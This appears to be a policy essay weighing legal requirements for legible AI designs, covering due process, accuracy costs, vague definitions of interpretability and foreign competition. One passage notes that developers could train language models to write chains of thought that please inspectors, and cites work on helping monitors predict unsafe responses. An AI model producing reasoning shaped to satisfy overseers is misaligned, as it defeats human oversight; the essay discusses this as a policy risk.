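The case for legally requiring legible designs is strongest when a system makes major decisions about individuals, though there are still good reasons to be careful about what a law requires. In *AI's growing due process problem*, Rane argues that due process in American law includes being able to understand the reasons for certain major decisions and contest them, and that AI is eroding both. Markets are unlikely to protect this right because the person who needs the reasons isn't the customer.

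Where an opaque model is the most accurate, a law requiring legible models leads to more wrong loan decisions and missed diagnoses. That loss is hardest to justify when somebody can check the output directly. If Lean has accepted a proof, for example, nobody needs to understand how the model found it. A readable system can still be unsafe, as the asthma rule showed, so a law that treated readability as proof of safety would be a mistake.

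Companies may also produce explanations mainly to satisfy the law. Lenders, for example, can already comply while disclosing very little in their credit letters. The danger is greater with language models because developers could train them to write reasoning that pleases inspectors. A law requiring good-looking chains of thought would encourage this much more than one giving auditors confidential access to the unedited text.

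Researchers don't agree on what "interpretable" means, so a law that used the word would leave companies and courts to argue over its meaning. Singer and colleagues argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench policies that don't work, but that waiting leaves serious risks in place. Starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements for audits and incident reports, is a reasonable response, though it does little for an applicant who needs a decision explained now.

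Legibility may also become easier to achieve. Bakker and Anwar found that their extra training stage helped monitors predict unsafe responses, even in models whose reasoning nobody had degraded. The stage needs neither labelled examples nor a monitor. If methods like this work on large models, companies might keep reasoning readable without a law requiring it. But they have more reason to invest in such methods if they know a law is coming.

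Foreign competition is the hardest objection to answer, and how strong it is depends on what the law covers. A rule about decisions can apply to every company that serves a country's residents. A foreign lender that wants American borrowers has to give them reasons too, so its home country's laws don't give it an advantage. A rule about how laboratories design their models is much easier to escape, because a foreign laboratory could train an opaque model at home, use it for its own research and sell only the results.
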